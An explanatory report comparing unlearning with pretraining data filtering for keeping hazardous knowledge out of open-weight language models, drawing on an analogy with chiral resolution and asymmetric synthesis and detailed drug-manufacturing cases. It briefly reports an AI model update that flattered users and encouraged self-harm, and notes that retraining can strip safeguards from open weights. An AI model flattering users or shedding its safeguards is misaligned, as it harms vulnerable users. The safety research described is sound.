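# Unlearning a hazardous capability or filtering it out before training: a comparison with chiral resolution and asymmetric synthesis

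## The two choices and the terms needed to compare them

Unlearning and data filtering are two ways to keep a hazardous capability out of a language model. A developer who plans to release a model that anyone can download and retrain has to choose between them, or combine them, before the release. With unlearning, the developer trains the model on all the available text and then changes it to remove the unwanted capability. With data filtering, the developer removes text on the subject before or during training. Drug chemists face a similar choice. Many drug molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and often the manufacturer wants only one. Chemists can make both forms and then separate them (chiral resolution), or they can use a reaction that makes more of one form than the other (asymmetric synthesis).

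### Open weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions of further text. The model's knowledge is in its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, define open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. Users of a closed model reach it only through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall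 the downloaded copies.

Whoever holds the weights can also switch off any filter that came with the model and train the model further on any text. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore only make this harder, and the question is how much harder.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company decided to release its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Staff ran their own tests of hazardous knowledge, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to find out the worst they could do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) had described a similar exercise, in which the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines released its models because it judged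 that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This standard offers little help to a developer releasing the most capable open model, because no existing open model is comparable. The best open models trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's estimates.

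A developer in that position would like to release the model without the hazardous capability. Thinking Machines describes doing this through data curation or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Training, loss and the two domains

Developers produce the weights in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which models acquire most of their core knowledge. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. For *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights this way on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of instructive and specialist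 text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It uses the same mechanism as pretraining, so an attacker with open weights only needs to train the model further, which makes this setting difficult to defend.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

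$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. If it gives the right token only one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. So a high loss on medical articles, say, suggests that the model knows little medicine.

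Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use loss in this way. They want a model that is bad at medicine but still good at everything else, including biology. Medicine is therefore the forget domain, the knowledge to keep out of the model, and everything else is the retain domain, the knowledge it should keep. They measure loss on medical articles for the forget domain, and on biology preprints and papers from other fields for the retain domain. Measuring loss somewhat favors filtering, because some forms of filtering act directly on loss, so they also test their largest models on medical exam questions and on health questions of the sort people type into a search engine.

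The two domains usually overlap. O'Brien and colleagues, who want to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, use a general exam called MMLU to check that ordinary biology survives. They leave out its virology questions because these overlap too much with the knowledge they want to remove. A developer has to decide where to separate the domains before either unlearning or filtering, and a poor decision harms the results of both methods.

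The usual basis for comparison is the unfiltered baseline, which is the same model trained on all the data. O'Brien and colleagues keep the architecture and the amount of training fixed, so that any difference between the filtered model and the baseline comes from the data. Relearning means regaining a missing capability through further training on related data, and tamper resistance is how much of that training it takes. Researchers measure it in tokens or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights. The research group EleutherAI ran O'Brien and colleagues' study with the UK AI Security Institute and summarized it in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its score on the forget domain stays below the baseline's after the attack. EleutherAI does not expect any filtered model to resist unlimited good data.

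### Stand-ins for real hazards

Most published experiments on either method remove something fairly harmless in place of the real hazard. One reason is that a public exam on how to build a weapon would help someone building one. Another is model size. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous capability, and nobody can measure the loss of an ability that a model never had. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, is large enough to learn some medicine. A harmless subject also lets researchers be fairly open about their data and results, as EleutherAI points out, so that others can look for mistakes.

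Much of this research uses the same stand-in for hazardous knowledge, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The questions were designed to test hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The published version has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The paper also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method that later studies often use for comparison.

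Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general science that a model should keep, red is the hazardous information itself, and yellow lies between them. The benchmark's questions all test yellow knowledge that leads up to red knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. The theory is that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack much of the red. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and two more reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitivity. Outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

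To check whether yellow knowledge tracks red knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had removed from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. They gave these questions to two models before and after unlearning, and accuracy was close to that on the public questions. This is decent evidence for biology, though it is limited to two models and one question format, and it does not cover the other two subjects.

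Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues reached 46% on the biology questions simply by picking the longest answer every time, so they use two stricter subsets. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

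WMDP's questions come with a collection of 24,453 scientific documents on the biology topics. Researchers use these documents as the text to unlearn, as a guide to what a filter should catch, and as training material for attempts to restore the knowledge. An attacker in these experiments therefore has text from the same source as the exam, which gives the attacker an advantage. The benchmark is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), an unlearning study, uses WMDP's documents as the text to forget and Wikipedia articles as the text to retain.

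Li and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, proposed unlearning chiefly for closed models, where the company removes the knowledge before giving customers access. They had doubts about filtering because users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The same objection applies to unlearning when the weights are open, so a comparison on open-weight models tests unlearning under harder conditions than they had in mind.

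### Enantiomers, racemates and enantiomeric excess

A molecule is chiral if no rotation makes it coincide with its mirror image, just as a left hand cannot be turned to match a right hand. Chemists call the two mirror-image forms enantiomers. The usual cause of chirality is a carbon atom bonded to four different groups, which can be arranged around it in two ways.

Enantiomers have the same melting point, boiling point and solubility, so ordinary separation methods do not work on them. Karayavuz and Karaaslan Kirmizioglu (2026) explain in *Chiral (Stereoselective) Drugs, Asymmetric Synthesis, and Racemic Resolution Methods* that proteins and enzymes are themselves chiral and occur in one form only, so the two enantiomers of a drug can behave differently in a patient. One may heal while the other is less effective, inactive or harmful. Sometimes both are useful. Eli Lilly sold one enantiomer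 of propoxyphene as a painkiller, Darvon, and the other as a cough medicine, Novrad.

A reaction with nothing chiral in it makes both enantiomers in equal amounts. The resulting 50:50 mixture is a racemate. To state how far a sample is from that mixture, chemists use the enantiomeric excess, or ee, which is the share of one enantiomer minus the share of the other. In the definition of IUPAC's *enantiomer excess (enantiomeric excess)*, an entry in the international chemistry union's dictionary of terms, the two fractions $F_{(+)}$ and $F_{(-)}$ add up to 1, and

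$$\text{ee} = 100\,\lvert F_{(+)} - F_{(-)} \rvert \ \text{percent}.$$

A racemate has an ee of 0% and a pure enantiomer has an ee of 100%. A 70:30 mixture has an ee of 70 − 30 = 40%. It is equivalent to 40 parts of the pure enantiomer plus 60 parts of racemate, which supply 30 of each form. A sample at 98% ee is 99% the wanted form and 1% the unwanted one, so the ee is not the wanted form's share of the sample, though it is easy to misread that way. Whether the 1% matters depends on what it does in the body.

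A pure sample may also lose its purity through racemisation. Under certain conditions, some enantiomers turn into their mirror images, and the sample drifts back towards a mixture of both.

### The pairing

Set side by side, the terms line up as follows.

| Chemistry | Language models |
|---|---|
| Racemate | Model trained on all the data |
| Wanted enantiomer | Retain domain |
| Unwanted enantiomer | Forget domain |
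| Chiral resolution | Unlearning |
| Asymmetric synthesis | Data filtering |
| Racemisation | Relearning |
| Enantiomeric excess | No single counterpart; one score for each domain |

The analogy fits poorly in the last row. The two fractions in a flask must add up to one, so a single number describes the mixture. But a model's weapons and biology scores can fall together, and a model that has forgotten everything would pass any test that covered only the forget domain. Researchers therefore have to report both scores.

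This report tests the analogy with chemistry. Weeds and typing errors can also be either removed afterwards or prevented, so that similarity alone teaches us nothing about language models. The chemistry is useful only if it leads to a prediction about models that could turn out to be false.

Two samples of the same drug at 99% ee, one from a resolution and one from an asymmetric synthesis, are the same substance, other impurities aside. Under the same conditions they racemise at the same rate, because how the molecules were made does not change their properties. If models worked this way, an unlearned model and a filtered model with equal scores on both domains would need the same amount of retraining to acquire or regain the capability. An experimenter can test this by fine-tuning both models on the same text and counting the steps each one needs.

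## How chemists obtain a single enantiomer

The test at the end of the last section starts with two samples of equal purity. Reaching that purity is most of the work, and a resolution usually uses far more material to do it than an asymmetric synthesis does.

Both routes need something that is already chiral because, as *On Solute Recovery and Productivity in Chiral Resolution through Solid-State Deracemization* (2024) notes, enantiomers behave differently only in chiral surroundings. Similarly, you can sort a heap of gloves into left and right by trying each one on a right hand, but not by weighing them. In the laboratory, a resolving agent, a catalyst or the starting material can serve as the right hand.

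### Separating a racemate by crystallisation

Louis Pasteur separated two enantiomers in 1848 by mechanically sorting crystals of a tartrate salt (Karayavuz and Karaaslan Kirmizioglu). This worked because each enantiomer of that salt forms its own crystals. Chemists call a racemate that crystallizes this way a conglomerate, and *Strategies for chiral separation* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts conglomerates at under 10% of racemates.

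For most other acids and bases, chemists use a resolving agent, a single enantiomer of a different compound that binds to both forms of the racemate. Suppose the racemate is an amine, which is a base. The chemist adds the (+) form of an acid, often tartaric acid, which is cheap because plants make it. The acid combines with the (+) and (−) forms of the amine to make two salts, (+)(+) and (−)(+). The mirror image of the (+)(+) salt would be (−)(−), which can't form because the flask contains no (−) acid. The two salts are therefore diastereomers, stereoisomers that are not mirror images of each other, and unlike enantiomers they differ in melting point and solubility.

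Ordinary crystallisation then separates the two salts. The less soluble one forms crystals while most of the other stays in solution, and the chemist filters out the crystals. Treating them with a stronger base frees the amine from the tartaric acid, which can be reused in the next batch.

Chemists often add only half as much resolving agent as amine. Ready's university lecture notes, *Kinetic Resolutions* (2022), give the example of a diamine in water and acetic acid. The tartaric acid added is enough to pair with one enantiomer, which drops out as a solid. The acetic acid, which is not chiral, keeps the other enantiomer in solution as a soluble salt. *Evolution of (S)-2-Aminobutanol Synthesis from Chemical Resolution to Biomanufacturing* (2026) describes an industrial crystallisation that also uses a half quantity of tartaric acid.

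A single crystallisation rarely separates the enantiomers completely. According to *Economic Separations of Organic Acidic or Basic Enantiomeric Mixtures* (2023), neither salt is pure at first. Sui and colleagues describe a process in which tartaric acid separated one enantiomer of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine at about 91% enantiomeric excess and 49% yield. Recrystallising the salt raises the purity further, but each round leaves some of the wanted salt in the solvent.

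The mechanism of resolution is also poorly understood, and chemists cannot predict which resolving agent will work. *Improved Resolution of 4-Chloromandelic Acid and the Effect of Chlorine Interactions* (2018) reports more than 10,000 successful resolutions in the literature but no firm principle for choosing the agent, so chemists screen candidates by trial and error.

### The 50% ceiling

Half of a racemate is the wrong enantiomer, so even a perfect separation yields only 50% of the material. In Sui and colleagues' comparison of the main techniques, every method that only separates the enantiomers has a yield below 50%, whether it uses crystals, chromatography columns or membranes.

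Chemists can get past the 50% limit on yield by turning the unwanted enantiomer back into a racemate, for example with a catalyst, and separating it again. If each round were perfect, the total yield would be 50% after one round, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. However, the molecule has to racemise without breaking down, and one that racemises easily may also do so later, in the finished product.

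Some processes separate the enantiomers and convert the unwanted one in the same vessel. In crystallisation with deracemisation, growing crystals take the wanted enantiomer out of the solution, while a racemising agent restores the balance there by converting some of the unwanted one. Chemists drive this by repeatedly heating and cooling the mixture or by grinding the crystals. Small crystals dissolve more easily than large ones, so the rarer form keeps dissolving and the more common form keeps growing. In principle, the whole racemate ends up as one enantiomer, a yield of 100%. Sui and colleagues also report a process that reached 100% by coupling racemisation to chromatography.

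### Kinetic resolution

A kinetic resolution separates enantiomers by how fast they react. The chemist adds a chiral catalyst or reagent that converts one enantiomer faster than the other, then stops the reaction partway. The unreacted material is now mostly the slower-reacting enantiomer. Most of the other has become a different compound, which ordinary methods can usually remove.

Greenhalgh, Taylor and Smith (2018), in *Best practice considerations for using the selectivity factor, s, as a metric*, define the selectivity factor $s$ as the rate constant of the fast enantiomer divided by that of the slow one. Measuring the two constants directly is difficult, so chemists calculate $s$ from the conversion $c$, which is the fraction of the racemate that has reacted, and the ee of the unreacted material, written as a fraction:

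$$s = \frac{k_{\text{fast}}}{k_{\text{slow}}} = \frac{\ln[(1-c)(1-ee)]}{\ln[(1-c)(1+ee)]}.$$

The formula assumes that each enantiomer reacts at a rate proportional to the amount of it that remains. Each amount then decays exponentially, so the fractions surviving after time $t$ are $e^{-k_{\text{slow}}t}$ and $e^{-k_{\text{fast}}t}$. These fractions can also be written in terms of $c$ and ee. A fraction $1-c$ of the material remains, and the slow enantiomer makes up $(1+ee)/2$ of it. The slow enantiomer began as half of the racemate, so its surviving fraction is $(1-c)(1+ee)$. Similarly, the fast enantiomer's is $(1-c)(1-ee)$. The logarithms of these fractions are $-k_{\text{slow}}t$ and $-k_{\text{fast}}t$, and dividing one by the other cancels $t$.

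If $s = 20$ and the wanted enantiomer is the slower-reacting one, the formula gives the remaining material an ee of about 79% at 50% conversion and about 98% at 60%. The extra conversion reduces the unwanted enantiomer from 11% to 1% of its original amount, but it also reduces the wanted one from 89% to 79%, because the catalyst still reacts with the wanted form, though more slowly.

Solving the formula for an ee of 99% shows how much material a given selectivity leaves.

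| Selectivity factor $s$ | Conversion needed for 99% ee | Material remaining, as a share of the racemate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 62% | 38% |
| 50 | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 52% | 48% |

Ready points out that any selectivity ($s$) above 1 can give material of any purity if the chemist accepts the loss of yield. At $s = 2$ the loss is impractically large, since reaching 99% ee leaves only 0.25% of the racemate. At $s = 100$ almost nothing is lost beyond the unwanted half.

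The trade works only for the unreacted material. The ee of the reaction's product is highest at the start, at $(s-1)/(s+1)$, or about 90% for $s = 20$. It falls to about 65% by 60% conversion, as the fast enantiomer runs out and more of the slow one reacts. Getting a purer product therefore takes a more selective catalyst rather than a longer reaction.

Measured results are close to the calculation. In *Engineered non-covalent π interactions as key elements for chiral recognition*, chemists stopped a reaction of a racemic ether at 59% conversion and recovered 40% of the starting material at 98% ee, which gives $s$ of about 23 by the formula. Ready lists much higher selectivities, with $s$ between 79 and 500, for a cobalt catalyst that opens epoxides (small, reactive rings containing oxygen) with water. Chemists using it recovered 41% to 47% of the epoxides at more than 99% ee, close to the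 50% ceiling.

The value of $s$ can be unreliable. Greenhalgh and colleagues calculate that at 52% conversion, an ee between 98.5% and 99.5% gives an $s$ between 102 and 138. The formula also fails if the reaction is reversible, if the material racemises along the way or if the rate is not proportional to the amount remaining. Chemists can check by calculating $s$ at several conversions, because if the value drifts, the formula does not apply. Ready suspects that many kinetic resolutions, perhaps most, would show more complicated kinetics "if anyone looked". Obtaining a purer product still means losing material, but the exact figures may be inaccurate.

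A dynamic kinetic resolution combines kinetic resolution and racemisation in the same flask. Here the wanted enantiomer is the one that reacts faster, and the chemist collects the product. As the fast enantiomer reacts, a second catalyst keeps converting the slow one into it, so the starting material stays close to 50:50 and all of it can eventually become product. With $s = 20$ and very fast racemisation, the product's ee would stay at its initial value of about 90% through full conversion, instead of falling to zero as it would in an ordinary kinetic resolution.

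This is difficult to arrange. *Synthesis of enantiomerically pure alcohols and amines via biocatalytic deracemisation methods* (2019) gives four conditions. The selectivity should be at least 20, and racemisation should be more than ten times as fast as the reaction of the slow enantiomer. The two catalysts must work in the same solvent and at the same temperature without deactivating each other. The racemisation catalyst must not racemise the product, because that would undo the separation.

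### Asymmetric catalysis

Asymmetric synthesis usually starts from a molecule that is not chiral but becomes chiral in a single reaction. For example, hydrogen can add to either face of a flat molecule, and the two faces give opposite enantiomers. The reaction favors one enantiomer as the molecule forms, so there is no racemate to separate afterward.

For either enantiomer to form, the reacting molecules have to pass over an energy barrier. Without anything chiral present, the two barriers are equally high and the result is a racemate. A chiral catalyst binds to the starting material, and the two arrangements that lead to opposite enantiomers are then diastereomers, like the two salts in a resolution. Their barriers differ in height by an amount that chemists write as $\Delta\Delta G^\ddagger$. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the height of the barrier, so the ratio of the two products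 is

$$\frac{\text{major}}{\text{minor}} = e^{\Delta\Delta G^\ddagger/RT},$$

where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, $RT$ is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole. A gap of 2 kcal/mol therefore gives a ratio of $e^{2/0.593}$, or about 29:1. About 96.7% of the product is the wanted enantiomer and 3.3% is the unwanted one, an ee of about 93%. Cooling the same reaction to −20 °C raises the ratio to about 53:1 and the ee to 96%, provided the gap itself stays the same.

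The ee rises more slowly as the energy gap grows. *Molecular Understanding and Practical In Silico Catalyst Design in Computational Organocatalysis* (Kee, 2023) reports that at −20 °C, the first 0.5 kcal/mol raises the ee from 0 to 46%, whereas going from 2.0 to 2.5 kcal/mol adds only 2.3 points. The ee understates the later gain, because that last 0.5 kcal/mol cuts the unwanted enantiomer by more than half, from 1.8% of the product to 0.7%.

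The same expression also gives the selectivity factor of a kinetic resolution, so the two methods are easy to compare. With a rate ratio of 20, a kinetic resolution can reach 98% ee, but only 40% of the material remains. An asymmetric synthesis with the same ratio turns all of the starting material into product, at 90% ee. Running the synthesis longer does not raise the ee, because new molecules form in the same ratio.

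In some reactions, the product does become purer as the reaction runs. Ready describes one in which the starting molecule has two equivalent double bonds and the catalyst mostly adds oxygen to one of them. If it adds oxygen to the wrong one, the remaining double bond reacts quickly, so the unwanted molecule soon takes up a second oxygen and becomes a different compound. The measured ee of the product rose from 84% after 3 hours to 93% after 24 hours and above 97% after 140 hours. This is a kinetic resolution of the product within an asymmetric synthesis, and it also loses material. The calculated yield peaks at 93%, then declines as the catalyst starts to consume the desired product as well.

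The first selective catalysts only slightly favored one enantiomer. In *Facts are the Enemy of Truth* (2013), the chemist Ryoji Noyori recalls a copper catalyst from 1966 that gave products at 6–10% ee, or about 55:45 at best. *The Journal of the American Chemical Society* rejected the manuscript. In 1968, William Knowles, at the chemical company Monsanto, reached 15% ee with a rhodium catalyst. *Catalytic asymmetric synthesis* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel Prize that Knowles and Noyori shared with Barry Sharpless, calls this too small to be of practical use. By 1974, Monsanto was using a better catalyst to produce the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA, with 95% ee in the key step. At room temperature, raising the ee from 15% to 95% means widening the energy gap between the reaction paths to the two enantiomers from about 0.2 to 2.2 kcal/mol.

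Chemists find chiral catalysts largely by experiment. In such a catalyst, a metal atom speeds up the reaction, and a chiral molecule attached to it, the ligand, makes the reaction favor one enantiomer. Noyori's group designed a ligand called BINAP whose shape suggested it would hold the starting material in one orientation, and with rhodium it did. But the starting material reacted best in a different orientation from the one in which it bound best. How well the catalyst and starting material fit together is therefore a poor guide to which product will form, so chemists have to test different solvents, temperatures and pressures.

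A good catalyst is worth the effort because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, one molecule of it can direct the formation of millions of product molecules. Where a suitable catalyst exists, chemists avoid the waste of resolving a racemate. A resolving agent can also be reused, but each batch needs roughly one molecule of it for every one or two molecules of racemate.

Chemists still need resolution, even to make catalysts for asymmetric synthesis. Noyori's group spent six years trying to obtain a single enantiomer of BINAP, a ligand later used in many asymmetric syntheses. Attempts to make it from an enantiomerically pure starting material were irreproducible or, more often, gave a racemic product. The group eventually made racemic BINAP and resolved it with a palladium complex that contained a chiral amine.

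### The chiral pool

A chemist can avoid having to select one enantiomer over the other by starting with a molecule that is already a single enantiomer. Living things make many of these, including sugars, amino acids and terpenes (the family of plant compounds that includes menthol). Chemists call this supply the chiral pool. The chemist must then build the rest of the target molecule without disturbing the existing chirality. The makers of the epilepsy drug lacosamide, for example, start from a derivative of the amino acid serine.

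Karayavuz and Karaaslan Kirmizioglu distinguish chiral pool synthesis from asymmetric synthesis proper, which creates chirality that the starting material lacked. A chiral pool synthesis consumes at least one molecule of pure starting material for every molecule of product, and the form the chemist needs may not occur in nature. *Resolution of Halogenated Mandelic Acids through Enantiospecific Co-Crystallization with Levetiracetam* (2021) lists the small number of sources and their cost as the main obstacles to chiral pool synthesis. For asymmetric synthesis, it lists long development times and high cost.

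Asymmetric synthesis uses a catalyst to bias the reaction without changing the starting material, whereas data filtering changes the training text and leaves the training procedure as it was. In that respect, filtering is closer to chiral pool synthesis, and its success should depend heavily on how pure the training text is.

### Raising the purity of a selective product

An ee of 93% is often too low for a drug, so chemists frequently finish an asymmetric synthesis with a crystallisation. How well this works depends on how the two enantiomers pack into crystals.

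In a conglomerate, each enantiomer forms its own crystals. A product at 93% enantiomeric excess (ee) contains 96.5 parts of the wanted enantiomer and 3.5 parts of the unwanted one. With the right amount of solvent, the 3.5 unwanted parts stay dissolved with 3.5 wanted parts, and the other 93 wanted parts crystallise in pure form.

Far more racemates form a racemic compound, a crystal that contains both enantiomers in equal numbers. *Experimental Determination of a Chiral Ternary Solubility Diagram and Its Interpretation* (2023) explains that this happens because opposite enantiomers attract each other more strongly than identical ones do. The pure enantiomer then crystallises first only if the product is purer than the eutectic, the composition at which racemic and pure crystals come out of solution together. If the product is less pure, the racemic compound crystallises first, and the crystals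 are less pure than the product the chemist started with.

With ee written as a fraction, the largest possible share of pure crystals is

$$\frac{ee_{\text{product}} - ee_{\text{eutectic}}}{1 - ee_{\text{eutectic}}}.$$

If a product has 93% ee and its eutectic is at 50% ee, at most 86% of the material can crystallise as the pure enantiomer. Of every 100 parts, the 3.5 unwanted ones stay in solution with 10.5 wanted ones. If the product had only 40% ee, no pure enantiomer would crystallise. The chemist could still filter off the racemic crystals and keep the solution, but its ee would rise no higher than 50%. Some products form solid solutions, in which the crystals contain both enantiomers in varying proportions, so a single crystallisation may raise the ee very little.

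Diastereomers are easier to purify than enantiomers, and some syntheses take advantage of this. The chemist temporarily attaches a chiral group, called an auxiliary, to the starting material. Since every molecule then carries the same chiral group, the reaction yields two diastereomers instead of two enantiomers. Karayavuz and Karaaslan Kirmizioglu describe a route to the drug ambrisentan in which this step produced a 20:1 mixture. One recrystallisation gave the pure isomer in 85% yield, out of a possible 95%. A final separation wastes little material when most of the product is already the desired isomer, whereas the same separation applied to a racemate would have discarded at least half.

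## What drug manufacture shows and what it predicts for models

Companies have made the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA by both routes on an industrial scale, so the two can be compared directly. Chemists label DOPA's two enantiomers R and S. L-DOPA is the S form, the only one that works as a drug.

### L-DOPA

Before Monsanto had a selective catalyst, it made racemic DOPA, separated the enantiomers and discarded the unwanted half, according to *William S Knowles, Nobelist for L-DOPA process dies at 95*, an obituary of the catalyst's inventor from the St. Louis section of the American Chemical Society. *Comprehensive Mass Analysis for Chemical Processes, a Case Study with L-Dopa Manufacture* (Li and Li, 2014) estimates how much material the commercial routes use. Li and Li, of the US Environmental Protection Agency, worked from patents and filled the gaps with standard laboratory procedures, so their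 figures are reconstructions rather than factory records.

| Route to L-DOPA | Source of the single enantiomer | Overall yield | Input per kg of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche | Resolution | 19.2% | 487 kg |
| Roche with recycling | Resolution and racemisation | 27.1% | 438 kg |
| Monsanto | Asymmetric hydrogenation | 47.2% | 104 kg |
| Ajinomoto | Enzyme that makes only the S form | 80% | 40 kg |

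Roche's process, from the late 1960s, makes a racemic intermediate in two steps. A chiral amine then crystallises with the S form, and a last step turns the crystals into the drug. The four steps have yields of 80%, 72%, 45% and 74%, for an overall yield of 19.2%. The third step, the resolution, comes close to its maximum possible yield of 50%, but it still loses more than half of the intermediate.

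Roche could also recycle the leftovers. *Comprehensive Mass Analysis of Commercial Processes for L-Dopa Manufacture*, Li and Li's (2014) supporting data for their study, reports that these had an 82% ee in favor of the R form, so 9% of the leftover material is still the wanted enantiomer. Racemising the leftovers recovers 75% of them. One round of recycling raises the overall yield to 27.1%, and on the same figures unlimited rounds would raise it to about 33%.

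Monsanto's process has no resolution step. Crystallising the product of its key reaction raises the ee from 95% to more than 99% and keeps 90% of the material. One molecule of catalyst makes about 20,000 molecules of product.

The totals in the last column exaggerate the advantage of asymmetric synthesis. Most of the difference between Roche's 487 kg and Monsanto's 104 kg is water, much of it from a Roche step that comes before the resolution and runs in very dilute solution. Counting only the reactants, Li and Li find 54 kg for Roche and 22 kg for Monsanto. That ratio of about 2.5 is a fairer estimate of how much the resolution increases the material needed, though it too includes other differences between the processes.

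The enzyme route is the most efficient, but it took decades to become so. Researchers at Kyoto University discovered the reaction in the 1960s, and Ajinomoto began commercial production in 1993. The early version yielded at most 10 grams of L-DOPA per litre, compared with 110 later. Li and Li estimate that the early version would have needed 259 kg of input per kilogram of drug, more than twice as much as Monsanto's process.

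Even so, the largest producer at the time of the study, Xinhua Pharmaceutical in China, used a resolution. Its seven-step process has a planned capacity of 300 tons a year, compared with a reported 110 tons for Ajinomoto's. Xinhua's yield is unknown because most of the procedure is secret.

A newer route starts from the chiral pool. *Novel Synthesis of Levadopa Improves Efficiency* (Stepan and Armstrong, 2024) summarizes a two-step process that turns the natural amino acid L-tyrosine into L-DOPA at 99% ee. The yield is 42%, slightly below Monsanto's, even though there is no wrong enantiomer to discard. Ordinary chemical losses can matter as much as the choice of route.

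### Naproxen and sitagliptin

Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, shows how far a company can improve a resolution. *Twenty Years of Naproxen Technology* (Harrington and Lodewijk, 1997) reports that Syntex, the drug's manufacturer, raised production yields from below 50% in 1984 to above 90% ten years later. Syntex switched to a cheap resolving agent made from glucose, which separated the enantiomers with more than 95% efficiency, and racemised the unwanted form so that it could be resolved again.

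The recycling saved material but took a lot of work. When Syntex reviewed its process in 1988, making the racemate accounted for one-third of the production cost, and resolution and racemisation accounted for the rest, most of which was labor. Harrington and Lodewijk concluded that a cheaper racemate would save little. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that Noyori's catalyst, an asymmetric alternative, gives naproxen in high yield and high enantiomeric excess.

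Merck has made the diabetes drug sitagliptin by three successive processes, all asymmetric. The first took eight steps and had an overall yield of 52%, according to *Synthesis of Sitagliptin Intermediate by a Multi-Enzymatic Cascade System*. The second used a single vessel to make the molecule that is then hydrogenated, which cut waste from 250 kg to 50 kg per kilogram of drug, according to *Solvents and sustainable chemistry*. This fivefold reduction between two asymmetric processes is as large as the gap between Roche and Monsanto, so total waste is a poor measure of the difference between resolution and asymmetric synthesis.

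The hydrogenation in the second process was only moderately selective, and Merck had to recrystallise the product as a phosphate salt. *Insight into Structure Activity Relationship of DPP-4 Inhibitors* gives the salt's yield as 96% and its purity as above 99.9%. Merck later replaced the hydrogenation with a transaminase, an enzyme that makes chiral amines.

Transaminases allow a cleaner comparison because the same kind of enzyme can perform either a kinetic resolution, by destroying one enantiomer of a racemic amine, or an asymmetric synthesis, by building a single enantiomer from an achiral ketone. *Advances in biosynthesis of chiral amide herbicides and the key enzymes* notes that chemists now use asymmetric synthesis more often because its theoretical yield is higher.

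### Why manufacturers still use resolution

Even if asymmetric synthesis wastes less, it has not displaced resolution. *Introduction* (Todd, 2014), the opening chapter of a book on separating enantiomers, cites an industry survey of 128 drug candidates, half of which were being developed as single enantiomers. The chiral pool supplied 55% of the chiral centres, resolution 28% and asymmetric synthesis only 10%. The survey dates from 2006 and may understate how common asymmetric synthesis is now.

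Todd attributes the pattern to economics as much as to science. Chemists have had resolving agents since 1853 and know many chiral acids and bases that work, whereas selective metal catalysts date only from 1968 and suit fewer molecules. He had a similar experience leading an open project to make a single enantiomer of an existing drug at a low price. The team first assessed asymmetric catalysts, but outside chemists urged them to try resolution instead, partly because of the price, and a resolution worked. Replacing one small group of atoms in the resolving agent with hydrogen was enough to make the opposite enantiomer crystallise.

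Which route is cheaper therefore depends on what a manufacturer already has. A company with a racemate and resolving agents may have a usable process sooner than one that must first find a catalyst.

### The 1992 FDA policy

The US Food and Drug Administration neither required a particular manufacturing route nor banned racemates. Until the late 1980s most chiral drugs were racemates, because separating enantiomers on a commercial scale was difficult. The FDA later explained that it acted because manufacturers could now produce pure enantiomers in quantity and laboratories could measure each enantiomer separately in blood.

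The FDA's *Development of New Stereoisomeric Drugs* (1992) allows companies to keep developing racemates and notes that the practice had led to few recognized harms. It asks manufacturers to establish how much of each enantiomer the drug contains, use a test that can distinguish them, and check whether one turns into the other during storage or in the body. The material in human trials should contain no more of any impurity than the material used in toxicity testing.

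Toxicity tests on the racemate are usually enough. If they reveal unexpected harm near the intended dose, the company should repeat the study with each enantiomer to find out whether only one is responsible. The FDA considers a single enantiomer particularly desirable where the other is toxic and adds no benefit. It mentions DOPA, whose unwanted form is linked to a shortage of certain white blood cells.

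A company that has already studied a racemate can develop one of its enantiomers with a shorter set of tests. The FDA accepts much of the old evidence because the S molecules in a racemate are the same as those in a pure S sample. The company still has to check whether the body handles them the same way without the R form.

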